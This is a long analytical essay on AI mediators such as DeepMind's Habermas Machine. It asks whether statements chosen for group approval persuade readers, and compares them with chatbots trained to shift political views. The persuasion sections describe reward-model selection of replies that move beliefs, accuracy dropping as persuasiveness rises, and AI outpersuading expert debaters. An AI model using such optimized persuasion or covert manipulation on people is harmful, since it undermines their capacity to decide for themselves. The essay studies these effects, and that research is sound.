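# Consensus statements optimized for group approval, and whether they are a form of persuasion

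## Group statements, approval and three meanings of persuasion

An AI mediator is a program that takes a group's written opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and writes a short text that everyone in the group should be able to accept. The best-studied one, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, writes many versions, predicts how much each member would agree with each, and returns the one with the highest predicted agreement across the group. Choosing words because people will agree with them sounds much like persuasion. Whether it is depends on how persuasion is defined, and on whether and how reading the text changes people's own views.

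A mediator, human or machine, collects each member's view and then writes something for the whole group to accept. The text that goes back to the group is the *group statement*, and the drafts that compete to become it are *candidate statements*. People did this job long before software did. In *caucus mediation*, the mediator meets each party privately before putting a proposal to all of them. Moore (1987), in *Caucus*, describes the private meeting as a way to break a deadlock. The mediator deliberately separates the parties and restricts communication between them to improve the odds of a settlement. In the famous case, Camp David in September 1978, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, stopped speaking to each other a couple of days into the summit. According to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, President Jimmy Carter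 then worked on proposals with one leader and afterwards with the other, until after several rounds of rewriting he had two agreements that both men could sign. Carter was using the "single negotiating text", a method devised by the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. Simmons traces its history in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*.

Privacy seems to help people talk. *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* reports on 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York, where people in private sessions showed less direct hostility, gave more information and proposed more new alternatives than in joint ones. Somebody chose when to call each private session, so privacy itself may not explain the whole difference. But the mediator ends up holding all the information. Jerome (2017), in *The case for private caucus*, defends the practice but reports critics' complaint that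 it keeps the parties from learning each other's interests. That complaint applies more strongly to the AI version. Moore's mediator usually sends the parties back to talk face to face, whereas people who use the Habermas Machine never meet, and they learn about one another through text that the machine wrote.

Human mediators have never been entirely uninvolved in persuasion either. *Changing Minds* (Stark and Frenkel, 2013) reviews the empirical research on persuasion and its implications for mediators, including for their long-running debate over whether to only run the discussion or also comment on the merits.

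A group often wants a text rather than a vote because it cannot act until its members settle on wording. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the article that introduced the Habermas Machine, gives contracts, diplomatic negotiations and constitutional conventions as examples. The people who sign a contract need not think it a good deal. A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), uses "common ground" in a sense from linguistics, where it means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe them deeply. On that reading, a statement that sets out exactly where a group disagrees can also be common ground.

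For DeepMind's first system of this kind, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a large language model to write statements that small groups of people in the UK would endorse. They also trained a *reward model*, which learns from human ratings to predict how a given person will judge a text, and used it to choose among the drafts. More than 70 percent of the time, groups preferred the results to those of a model that had only been given a prompt. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, followed in 2024. It kept the same basic design, chose the winning statement by a simulated ranked vote, and added a round in which participants criticize that statement and the machine revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, who were trained for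 the task but were not professionals, by 56 percent to 44. In March 2026, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, a paper on voting rules for such systems, still called it perhaps the most prominent AI tool for the purpose.

### Approving a text and holding a position

Researchers studying these systems ask participants two questions that look alike. The first measures *endorsement*, which is how far a participant agrees with a statement, given as a rating or ranking. In the 2024 experiments, the wording was "do you personally agree with this statement?" The second measures the participant's *position*, which is how far they agree with a fixed proposition, such as "Taxes are too high", worded the same way before and after the process. Endorsement can rise because the mediator rewrote the statement, but agreement with the fixed proposition can rise only if the participant has changed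 their mind, or has at least filled in the scale differently.

In a hypothetical block of flats, residents are arguing about whether to allow dogs. Marta, who is against it, gives "The building should allow dogs" a 2 on a seven-point scale. She also gives a 2 to the first draft of a statement for the residents, "We would like the building to allow dogs". The second draft states that most residents would welcome dogs, that a few have allergies or work nights, and that any change should start with a six-month trial and a rule about barking. Marta gives it a 6 because it describes her neighbours correctly, mentions the night shifts, and proposes a trial she can live with. Her endorsement of the group statement has risen by four points, but her position on dogs hasn't changed, and when asked again she still gives "The building should allow dogs" a 2.

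The opposite can also happen. A dog-lover might read about the allergies and change his mind, but still rate the statement low because he finds it evasive.

The two measures are easy to confuse when reading results. Bakker and colleagues asked participants for their positions at the start and found that the group was split in about half of the rounds. In those rounds, 65.6 percent of the model's statements divided the group less than the original proposition had, and in 40.8 percent of those rounds every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the statements. This is a success for the statements, but the group was rating a different text the second time, so division could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

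### Effect, direction and selection

Persuasion in the ordinary sense requires more than changing someone's mind. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) starts from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state" by communication, where the other person has some measure of freedom. On McKenna's reading, the effort must succeed, so someone who argues and fails has only tried to persuade. It must also be intentional, so someone whose chance remark changes a listener's mind has not persuaded the listener. The listener's attitude has to move in the direction the persuader wanted, and the listener has to change it freely, which is meant to rule out coercion, indoctrination and manipulation.

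A mediator built to maximize endorsement fits this definition badly. Its texts may change minds even though its makers did not intend them to and preferred no outcome. The term "mental state" is also broad enough to cover Marta's liking for a well-judged paragraph about dogs. It therefore helps to separate the meanings of "persuasion" and ask what evidence would establish each.

A *persuasive effect* is a change in a reader's position that comes from reading a text, whether or not anyone intended it. To show one, researchers need position ratings and a comparison group, because people may change their positions after thinking about an issue for an hour, whatever they read. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used the standard measure in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They subtracted the average opinion of a control group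 from that of people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot.

This measure can miss a mediator's effect. Suppose that two people start at 2 and 6 on the scale and both move to 4 after reading a group statement. Each has moved two points, but the average is still 4, so the difference in averages is zero. A study of mediation therefore has to look at *convergence*, the movement of members' positions toward one another, as well as at the average. It also needs a well-chosen comparison group, such as people who read each other's opinions without a mediator.

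*Directed persuasion* means choosing or training text to move readers toward a position that someone fixed in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues did this openly, for research. Christopher Summerfield, a senior author of the study, is also an author of both DeepMind mediator papers. They told each model which stance to argue for. For some models, they also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's belief. The chatbot then produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the one with the highest predicted shift was sent. This selection added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points on average for models that the big developers had already tuned. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a method for training AI persuaders in which the model gets its main reward when the listener's agreement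 with a given target claim increases.

Directed persuasion uses a process close to a mediator's, in which a reward model picks one of many drafts, but it can be identified by its target. The best evidence is a stance written into the instructions or the reward. If neither is available, an outsider can check whether positions shift to the same side across many groups, whatever their members thought at first. This evidence is weaker, because many groups might independently find the same argument convincing. An experimenter with access to the system can run a better test by reversing the target and checking whether readers' positions reverse too.

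*Undirected persuasion* means choosing or training text by a score that rises when readers' views change in any direction. For example, an operator might keep the statements after which group members' views were closest together and train the next model on those, without caring whether the groups converged on higher taxes or lower ones. O'Keefe's definition, as McKenna reads it, probably would not count this as persuasion, because nobody wants the readers to arrive at any particular view.

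Undirected persuasion might also come about by accident. Participants rate a statement after reading it, and someone it has just persuaded will presumably rate it highly. How much of an endorsement score comes from this, and how much from agreement with what people already thought, is an empirical question. Showing that a statement changes minds would not settle it, because a statement can do so even if the score used to select it did not reward persuasion. A better test would randomly assign readers high-scoring or low-scoring drafts and measure whether the high-scoring drafts shift their positions further.

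### Reasons and manipulation

Most worries about persuasion are about how a text moves people, which the discussion so far hasn't covered. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover two main forms (McKenna, by contrast, puts manipulation outside persuasion altogether). *Rational persuasion* works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's capacity to decide for themselves. If one of Marta's neighbours turns against dogs because the statement told him about two residents with allergies, he has been rationally persuaded. It would be manipulation if the statement claimed that everybody agrees when three people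 don't, and he went along with it, even if the mediator had no view about dogs.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make the distinction look even harder to maintain. The most effective of the eight strategies they tested was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which was 27 percent more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a listener could respond reasonably to what looked like evidence and still be misinformed.

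A writer can also mislead by choosing which true statements to include. McKenna gives the example of a historian who picks only the facts that flatter a favourite figure. Mediators have to choose what to include as well. In the 2024 experiments, five participants together wrote about 325 words on an average question, while the Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators. Statements that short have to leave out most of the participants' wording, and may also leave out some of their reasons.

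### What the developers deny

In the introduction to their 2022 paper, Bakker and colleagues state that they trained the model to work from the opinions that the group supplies, not to take up a particular opinion or "persuade others of any one view". They repeat this under the heading "Misuse for persuasion", where they also warn that a system able to bring people round to a particular viewpoint "could learn to present arguments in a manipulative or coercive manner". They say research on the topic has to include ways of preventing this.

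Bakker and colleagues use the words "any one" in their denial, which limits it to directed persuasion, and they make it only about the training. Their account of the method supports the denial within those limits, since the reward model predicts agreement from a person's own opinion and has no target stance. They include the warning because somebody else could later use or alter such a system in harmful ways. The warning is also about directed persuasion, since it concerns a system that pushes "a particular viewpoint".

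Denying that a model was trained to favour any one view does not rule out persuasive effects. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that participants' positions had converged, although the team had trained the machine only to maximize endorsement. The denial also leaves room for undirected persuasion, because a developer could make it truthfully even if the model's score rewarded texts that changed people's views in any direction.

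In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues go further and write that AI should not "manipulate participants into agreement". They also cite surveys from the 2024 experiments in which participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. These surveys are decent evidence against heavy-handed pressure, but much weaker evidence against manipulation, which on most philosophical accounts works covertly, so people who were successfully manipulated would have no pressure to report.

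## How the mediator writes and selects a statement

The Habermas Machine uses one language model to write drafts, another to predict how members would rank them, and a voting rule to pick the winner. The two models learned from different human judgments, so determining what the system optimizes for requires looking at the judgments behind each model.

### From private opinions to a final vote

In the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues sorted people into groups of about five. Each group worked through three questions in about an hour. Participants first rated their position on all three questions. For each question, they then had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and they typically gave reasons as well as a stance.

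The writing model, a version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), received the opinions and produced 16 candidate statements. A Chinchilla model with 1.4 billion parameters served as the reward model and scored every candidate for every member. Sorting each member's scores from high to low gave a predicted ranking, and the Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked votes, combined the members' rankings to find a winner.

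The team ran the whole procedure several times, so participants saw more than one such winner. According to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the article's supplementary materials, a group normally received four statements out of 64 drafts. Participants rated the four for agreement and quality and then ranked them, and a second Schulze election used these actual rankings to choose one.

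Each participant then wrote a private critique of the chosen statement. The writing model used the critiques, the original opinions and the statement to produce revised candidates, which again went through a simulated election and then a real one. Finally, participants chose between the initial winner and the revised one, mostly preferring the revised one, and answered a short survey about whether their views had changed. They rated their positions again only after all three questions. They knew throughout that an algorithm had written the statements.

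A revised statement that reaches the final vote has been selected twice, first by a model and then by the people who go on to judge it. Some of its approval therefore comes from the group's own choice among the options rather than from the machine's predictions.

### What the two models learned from

The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. Chinchilla wrote most of the questions. Tessler and colleagues had it generate 10,000 from 175 handwritten examples, then removed those that were unclear, unsafe or unlikely to divide people, which left about 5,500. They kept 12 topics out of the training to test the system on unfamiliar subjects.

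The writing model learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the desired output. The examples were statements from earlier rounds that participants had rated highly for quality. The *Habermas Machine* explainer gives the cut-off as an average rating above 5 on a seven-point scale, and reports three rounds of rating and fine-tuning, each with new participants.

In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues told participants to judge the quality of the writing regardless of how much they agreed with it, and described a good statement as clear and coherent, with reasons for its position. They did not filter the training examples by agreement because they wanted drafts with a variety of stances to select from using the reward model.

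Approval could still influence the writing model in two ways. People may judge a statement's quality by how much they agree with it, as Bakker and colleagues acknowledge. After the first round of training, the reward model also selected which statements participants saw, based on predicted agreement, so the good statements that became the writing model's later examples had already been filtered for expected popularity.

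The reward model learned from preferences directly. When a participant ranks four statements, the ranking can be broken into six pairs, each with a preferred and a less preferred statement. Tessler and colleagues used such pairs to fit a *Bradley-Terry model*, a method from the 1950s for turning comparisons into scores. In its standard form, the probability that member *i* prefers statement A to statement B is

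$$P_i(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_i(A)}}{e^{r_i(A)} + e^{r_i(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i(A) - r_i(B))}}$$

where $r_i(A)$ is the score that the reward model gives statement A for that member. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance either way. A lead of one point means about 73 percent, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to the choices that people really made.

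The model computes $r_i(A)$ from the question, member *i*'s written opinion and statement A, plus the member's critique in the second phase. It receives no input from the other members and no information about whether anyone's position later changed. As a side task in training, the model also predicted whether participants would rate a statement's quality high or low, so its scores may not reflect agreement alone.

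The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score for Marta, the resident who opposed dogs in the earlier example, would not change any of her predicted choices. The scores can therefore show that she prefers one draft to another, but not that she likes a draft more than her neighbour does, even if it scores 3 for her and 2 for the neighbour.

### A small election

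Suppose five residents of Marta's building are choosing among three drafts. Draft A would allow dogs at once, draft B would start a six-month trial, and draft C would keep the ban. Two residents rank them A, B, C. Marta and one other resident rank them C, B, A. The fifth resident ranks them B, A, C.

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last with one. The Schulze method starts by comparing the drafts two at a time. B beats A 3 to 2, with the votes of the two residents who want the ban and the fifth resident. It also beats C 3 to 2, with the votes of the two dog-lovers and the fifth resident. A draft that beats every rival wins under the Schulze method, so the group gets B, the trial, even though it was the first choice of only one resident. A system that eliminated the draft with the fewest first choices would have removed B first and then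 elected A.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. In a group of nine, A might beat B by 7 to 2, B might beat C by 6 to 3, and C might beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. The narrowest win in A's chain to C, through B, has 6 votes. C's win over A has 5, so A ranks above C. A ranks above B by the same method and wins.

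Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule with "independence of clones", meaning that very similar candidates don't split the vote. This matters when one model writes all 16 drafts. If three drafts were slightly different versions of the trial proposal, counting only first choices would split its supporters three ways, but under the Schulze method the near-copies would not hurt the proposal's chances.

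The rule selects a compromise in the example, but it doesn't require one. If three of the five residents had ranked A first, A would have won however strongly the other two objected. The model that writes the 16 drafts is given everyone's opinions, which should keep most of the drafts away from the extremes. The election protects a minority only to the extent that its members' lower rankings can change the result of a contest.

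### Adding up scores

Bakker and colleagues had no election in their 2022 system. They treated each member's predicted agreement as a number that could be compared with other people's, and combined the numbers with a *social welfare function*, a formula that economists use to turn individual well-being into a single figure for the group. With $u_i$ as the predicted agreement of member *i* in a group of *n*, the formula was

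$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

for every value of $\alpha$ from zero up except 1, where the geometric mean takes its place. The number $\alpha$ sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the *utilitarian* choice. As $\alpha$ grows towards infinity the result approaches the lowest score in the group, so the system picks whichever statement the least satisfied member likes best. This end is called *Rawlsian*, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

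These rules and the Schulze method can each select a different draft, as they do with the invented scores below. Draft P wins under the Schulze method because three of the five members prefer it to both alternatives.

| Draft | Predicted scores of five members | Average | Lowest | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5.0 | 2 | Schulze method |
| Q | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.4 | 3 | Utilitarian function |
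| R | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4 | Rawlsian function |

The choice of function made no reliable difference to people's ratings. Bakker and colleagues had the system pick statements with the utilitarian function, the Rawlsian one and the geometric mean, and found that none did best by its own standard. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of what was expected, with the utilitarian picks pleasing the least satisfied member more than the Rawlsian picks did.

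Their explanation is that the utilitarian version already raised the lowest ratings, so the functions tended to favour similar statements. Another reason may be that they trained their reward model on pairs of statements rated by the same person, which leaves the general level of each person's scores only loosely constrained. This doesn't change which draft the utilitarian function ranks highest, because adding ten points to all of Marta's scores raises every draft's average equally. The Rawlsian function depends on who has the lowest score, so if Marta's scores are all too high, the system may favour a draft that suits somebody else when she is the unhappiest person in the group.

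The later switch to rankings avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences. In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call such comparisons questionable and warn that a participant might gain influence by dramatically overstating a like or dislike. With rankings, the most a participant can do against a draft is rank it last.

### Which part contributes most

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues compared the full first-generation system with versions that lacked one or more parts. Fine-tuning the writing model raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49 percent over a model that had only seen a few examples in its prompt. Having the reward model choose among 16 drafts, instead of showing people a single draft, raised them by about 13 percent. On topics absent from the training data, the two gains were closer, at about 42 and 30 percent.

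For the 2024 system, the order seems to have reversed. Tessler and colleagues write in their follow-up that the simulated election (the reward model and the voting rule together) was "most responsible" for statements that groups endorsed highly, though they give no effect sizes there. The experiments on this system were better designed to answer the question because they included an untuned writing model combined with a simulated election. The 2022 comparison lacked that combination, so it could show only what selection adds to drafts that fine-tuning has already improved.

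If the 2024 result is right, most of the gain in endorsement comes from the part of the system that learned from people's preferences. That part chooses the best of 16 texts but doesn't write any of them, which limits how far it can move a statement towards what readers will like.

The writing model has more freedom than the word "mediator" suggests. In a session on compulsory voting described in the *Habermas Machine* explainer, the winning statement mostly opposed fining non-voters and suggested that the government encourage turnout by other means. None of the participants had proposed this. The model added the idea itself, though a good human mediator might have done the same, and the group did vote for the statement.

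Tessler and colleagues also compared their tuned system with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that they prompted but did not train further, and reported evidence that the smaller, tuned model performed better. According to the explainer, the comparison tested how well Gemini and the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model predicted people's rankings of candidate statements, not how well they wrote statements. Gemini made predictions in two ways, by ranking the candidates directly and by the probability it assigned to each candidate's wording after reading the person's opinion. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model. So in 2024, training on a few thousand people's rankings helped more with this task than a larger model's general ability. Language models have improved enormously since, so the result doesn't show how well a prompted model would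 do now.

### Other ways to produce a statement

Several newer systems don't use a reward model trained on human ratings. The simplest approach is to prompt a language model for a statement directly. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), by Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia, describes a method that identifies a group of users and prompts a language model with information about them to write one statement on their behalf. The prompt contains instructions to take a "single, clear stance" and avoid listing multiple viewpoints, which is nearly the opposite of what a mediator does. The statement becomes part of a slate of several, which can represent disagreement through differences between statements, so no single text has to satisfy everybody.

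In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that fairness enters the Habermas Machine only at the vote, after a language model has generated the candidate statements by an opaque process. The objection has some force, since Tessler and colleagues say they did nothing to make the 16 candidates represent the group's range of views, beyond preventing exact duplicates.

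Blair and Larson build fairness into the writing, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They prompt a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each member's opinion separately, and use the probability it gives a possible next token as a measure of how well that token suits the member. Their best method keeps four partial statements at every step and judges each by how well it suits the member it suits least. They also prove a fairness guarantee, but it applies to a lottery over many statements rather than to any single one.

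Blair and Larson compared systems by measuring how surprising each finished statement was to the model standing in for the worst-served member, where lower is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's public data, their method averaged 2.87, the best of four ordinary Llama drafts 6.35, and the Habermas Machine's own statements 15.69. Because choosing among ordinary Llama drafts was enough to close most of the gap, much of the difference may come from Llama models giving lower surprise scores to Llama's prose. Blair and Larson also suggest that the change of model could be responsible.

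No participants rated these statements. A separate check compared the model's probabilities with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, and the paper describes the correlation as "still somewhat low". Scoring statements by word probabilities is also one of the two methods that did worse than the tuned reward model in the Gemini comparison. The search clearly optimizes its own score, but it is not known whether people would endorse the results.

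*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a third project, a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them, remembers their views and takes part in deliberations for them. The agents write the opinions and the candidate statements, then rank the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Bakker, the first author of the 2022 study, is a co-author of the paper.

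Low and colleagues compared ten ways of arriving at one statement, using the opinions from ten of the site's deliberations. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, estimated from each agent's profile whether that agent would feel better represented by a given statement or by the output of one plain prompt. The site's own method won 62 percent of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93 percent from the other. Replacing the Schulze method with a Bradley-Terry tally of the same rankings lowered its win rate by only about five percentage points with either judge, which fits the 2022 finding that the aggregation rule matters less than one might expect.

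In the variant most like the Habermas Machine, a language model wrote 15 candidate statements and the agents ranked them. The winning statement lost to the one from a single plain prompt, taking 24 percent of one judge's verdicts and 36 percent of the other's. This is weak evidence against the Habermas Machine itself, because its writing model learned from human ratings, while the prompt in this variant asked for candidates that pointed in distinct policy directions. The verdicts are also hard to trust, because the judges disagreed widely in another comparison. When a single prompt asked for a specific statement, one judge preferred the result to the plain version 26 percent of the time and the other 87 percent.

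They agreed more about usefulness, and both found that the specific statement gave policymakers far more to act on than the site's winning statements did. Low and colleagues see a trade-off, because a text that stays close to the views everyone shares tends to become generic, while one that names a deadline or a responsible body will lose someone's support.

Agents' opinions also vary less than people's. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. A statement on Habermolt can win its election before any human has read it, and so without having persuaded anyone.

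## What an approval score rewards, compared with a persuasion score

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated each statement after reading it, so the ratings used to train the reward model might reflect views that the statement had already changed.

A statement can therefore score well because it fits what the reader already thought, because it changed the reader's mind, or because it is well written. Marta gave the compromise draft a 6 and still opposed dogs. A neighbour who dropped his opposition to any change because of the draft's argument for a trial might also give it a 6, and the reward model would receive the same score from both.

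On a scale from 0 to 100, let $x$ be the reader's position before reading, $y$ the position afterwards and $s$ the place where the statement stands. If people endorse statements that are close to their own view, a simple model of a rating is

$$e = \underbrace{(100 - |s - x|)}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{(|s - x| - |s - y|)}_{\text{movement}} + \underbrace{w}_{\text{writing}}$$

where $w$ stands for whatever the reader adds or takes off for the quality of the text. The two $|s - x|$ terms cancel. The rating therefore depends on where the reader ended up, and nobody can recover the starting point from it. To split a score into its parts, researchers would need each reader's position immediately before and after each statement. Tessler and colleagues measured positions only at the start and end of the whole session.

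There is some evidence for two of the three terms, fit and writing. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left a member's opinion out of the prompt without telling anyone, and found that the excluded members were more likely to dissent from the result. We would expect this if fit matters a lot, because a statement that won approval purely by persuading people would work about as well on members whose opinions the model had never seen. Tessler and colleagues found that a statement's length affected its endorsement ratings, although the machine still beat the human mediators after they controlled for length. Length is ambiguous evidence about writing, though, because a longer text looks more thorough but also has room for more people's concerns and more arguments that could change a reader's mind.

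### A worked example

Suppose the three members of a group hold positions of 20, 50 and 80. Without the writing term, each member's endorsement is 100 minus the distance between the statement and the member's position after reading.

Statement A is at 50 and changes nobody's position. The outer members are 30 points away and give it 70, the middle member gives it 100, and the average is 80. Statement B is also at 50, but it has a better argument and moves each reader up to 10 points closer. Statement C is at 65, well to one side of the middle member. It is the most persuasive of the three and moves each reader up to 20 points closer, which takes the member at 20 to 40 and the other two to 65.

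| Statement | Stands at | Fit | Movement | Average endorsement | Positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20, 50, 80 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 30, 50, 70 |
| C | 65 | 75 | 16.7 | 91.7 | 40, 65, 65 |

A system that maximizes average endorsement picks C, which fits the group worst. If C didn't change readers' positions, its average endorsement would be 75, lower than that of either other statement. The group's average position also rises from 50 to 56.7, although none of the system's designers wanted it to.

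A persuader trying to move the group towards 100 would also choose C. One trying to move it towards 0 would choose C's mirror image, a statement at 35 with the same pull. The two statements tie under the mediator's rule, because both have an average approval of 91.7. The rule here rewards persuasion in either direction, and which way the group moves depends on which side happens to have the more persuasive draft. Statement B would be useless to either persuader, because it brings the outer members 20 points closer together without changing the group's average position.

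The example assumes that candidate statements differ in how far they move people, and that the reward model can predict the difference. If every statement drew readers up to 20 points closer, a statement at 50 would average 93.3 and beat C. C would also lose if the statements differed in persuasiveness but the reward model couldn't predict which were more persuasive, because it could then score them only on how well they fit readers' existing views and how well they were written.

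The difference between the drafts doesn't have to be large. In this group, a statement loses one point of average endorsement for every three points it is off-centre, as long as it stays between the outer members. C is 15 points off-centre, so it starts five points behind A and needs a pull of more than five points to beat it. A draft with a two-point pull could beat A if it were less than six points off-centre. But it would hardly shift the group's average position, because the members on either side of it would move in opposite directions.

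Averages of this kind apply to the 2022 system. The 2024 reward model was trained on rankings that people made after reading all the statements, so each reader judged every statement from the same position. B loses its advantage over A, since the two are at the same point (unless the reader likes B for containing the argument that convinced them). C keeps its advantage. Before reading, the members at 20 and 50 both prefer A to C, so A would win a vote by 2 to 1. If they read both and only C changes their positions, the three members end up at 40, 65 and 65. The first still prefers A, but the other two prefer C, so C wins by 2 to 1. Rankings therefore still reward a text for moving people towards itself and away from its rivals, though not merely for moving them.

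The reward model could learn this without representing persuasion. It receives only the moderate opinion that the middle member wrote at the start. When she ranks C first, the model learns that moderates like texts such as C. The training example is the same whether she always liked that sort of text or has only just come to like it.

Tessler and colleagues found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected what the rest of their group had thought at the start. The team took this to suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift, but people who had shifted for some other reason may then have found the statement easier to endorse. Either way, this is a correlation across readers, while the worked example depends on a difference across drafts. Nobody has measured whether the drafts that score highest with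 the Habermas Machine's reward model also move people furthest.

### A reward model trained on changed beliefs

Both halves of the assumption do hold in a related setting, the political chatbots studied by Hackenburg and colleagues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) appeared in *Science* with the same main results as the preprint. The team trained its reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on people's answers to three questions about an issue, given on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

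| | Habermas Machine | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied as the label | Rankings of statements after reading them | Positions before and after a conversation |
| Target | None fixed in advance | A stance written into the prompt |
| What the reward model receives | The question, one person's written opinion and a candidate | The conversation so far and a candidate reply, sometimes with personal details |
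| Selection | One of 16 drafts | One of 12 or 20 replies, at every turn |
| What the reader gets | Statements of about 126 words | A conversation averaging 7 turns and 9 minutes |

The two scores differ most in their training labels. The chatbot's reward model learned from changes in position, so a person who already agreed and didn't move added nothing to the score. The mediator's data would count the same person as a success. The target also matters, because the chatbot's score fell when a listener moved the wrong way, whereas a mediator isn't trying to move people in a particular direction.

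The two kinds of training overlap. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the chatbot's reward model to predict persuasion, and also to predict whether the user would give a message a thumbs-up and how the user would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. They included these side tasks to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely. They evidently expected that what people like would help somewhat in predicting what changes their minds.

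On the two open-source Llama models, selection added 2.32 percentage points to a baseline effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. Fine-tuning the same models on more than 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which wasn't statistically significant. So replies differ in persuasive effect, and a reward model can identify the more persuasive ones. The gain was much smaller on models that their developers had already tuned, and it came entirely from one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are so consistent that selecting among them makes little difference. They also had the reward model select only among replies written under one persuasion strategy, and expect selecting across strategies to work better.

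Bakker and colleagues kept drafts with a variety of stances, which lets the mediator find a statement that fits the group but may also give the reward model more differences in persuasive effect to select on. But the drafts are all attempts at the same compromise text, and they may differ a good deal in stance while hardly differing in how convincing they are.

The persuasion results also suggest a way to tell fit from movement. Giving the chatbots or their reward models personal information about the listener, such as initial position and reasons, added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, on a baseline of 8.5. What persuades one person seems to persuade most others, but fit depends on the person, and a statement that suits Marta may infuriate the dog-lover upstairs. An experimenter could therefore hide members' opinions from a mediator's reward model and measure how much less accurate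 its predictions become. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the score mainly measures fit, while a small one would leave movement and writing as the likelier explanations.

Selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points on the open-source models. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making more claims than a source of persuasion. Selection also raised the number of checkable claims per conversation, and telling one model to use made-up information increased its inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive.

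The closest thing to a group statement in these experiments is the single 200-word message that some participants read instead of having a conversation. These messages moved readers by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models were more persuasive by 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. The messages' effects are a rough upper limit on what one reading of a group statement could do, because the messages were longer and deliberately argued for one side. But participants in a mediation also compare several statements, write a critique and read the revision. Nobody knows whether that makes the text more persuasive or helps people resist it.

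### Out-persuading experts

Persuasive chatbots have since improved. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which measured the effect on 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers, who had typically had around 10,000 similar conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people gave 14.7 pence more of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children when persuaded by the AI than by canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years.

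Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them still left a gap of 4.1 points. Without limits, the AI answered almost instantly and averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers made it take about 92 seconds per reply and write only about 55 words, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

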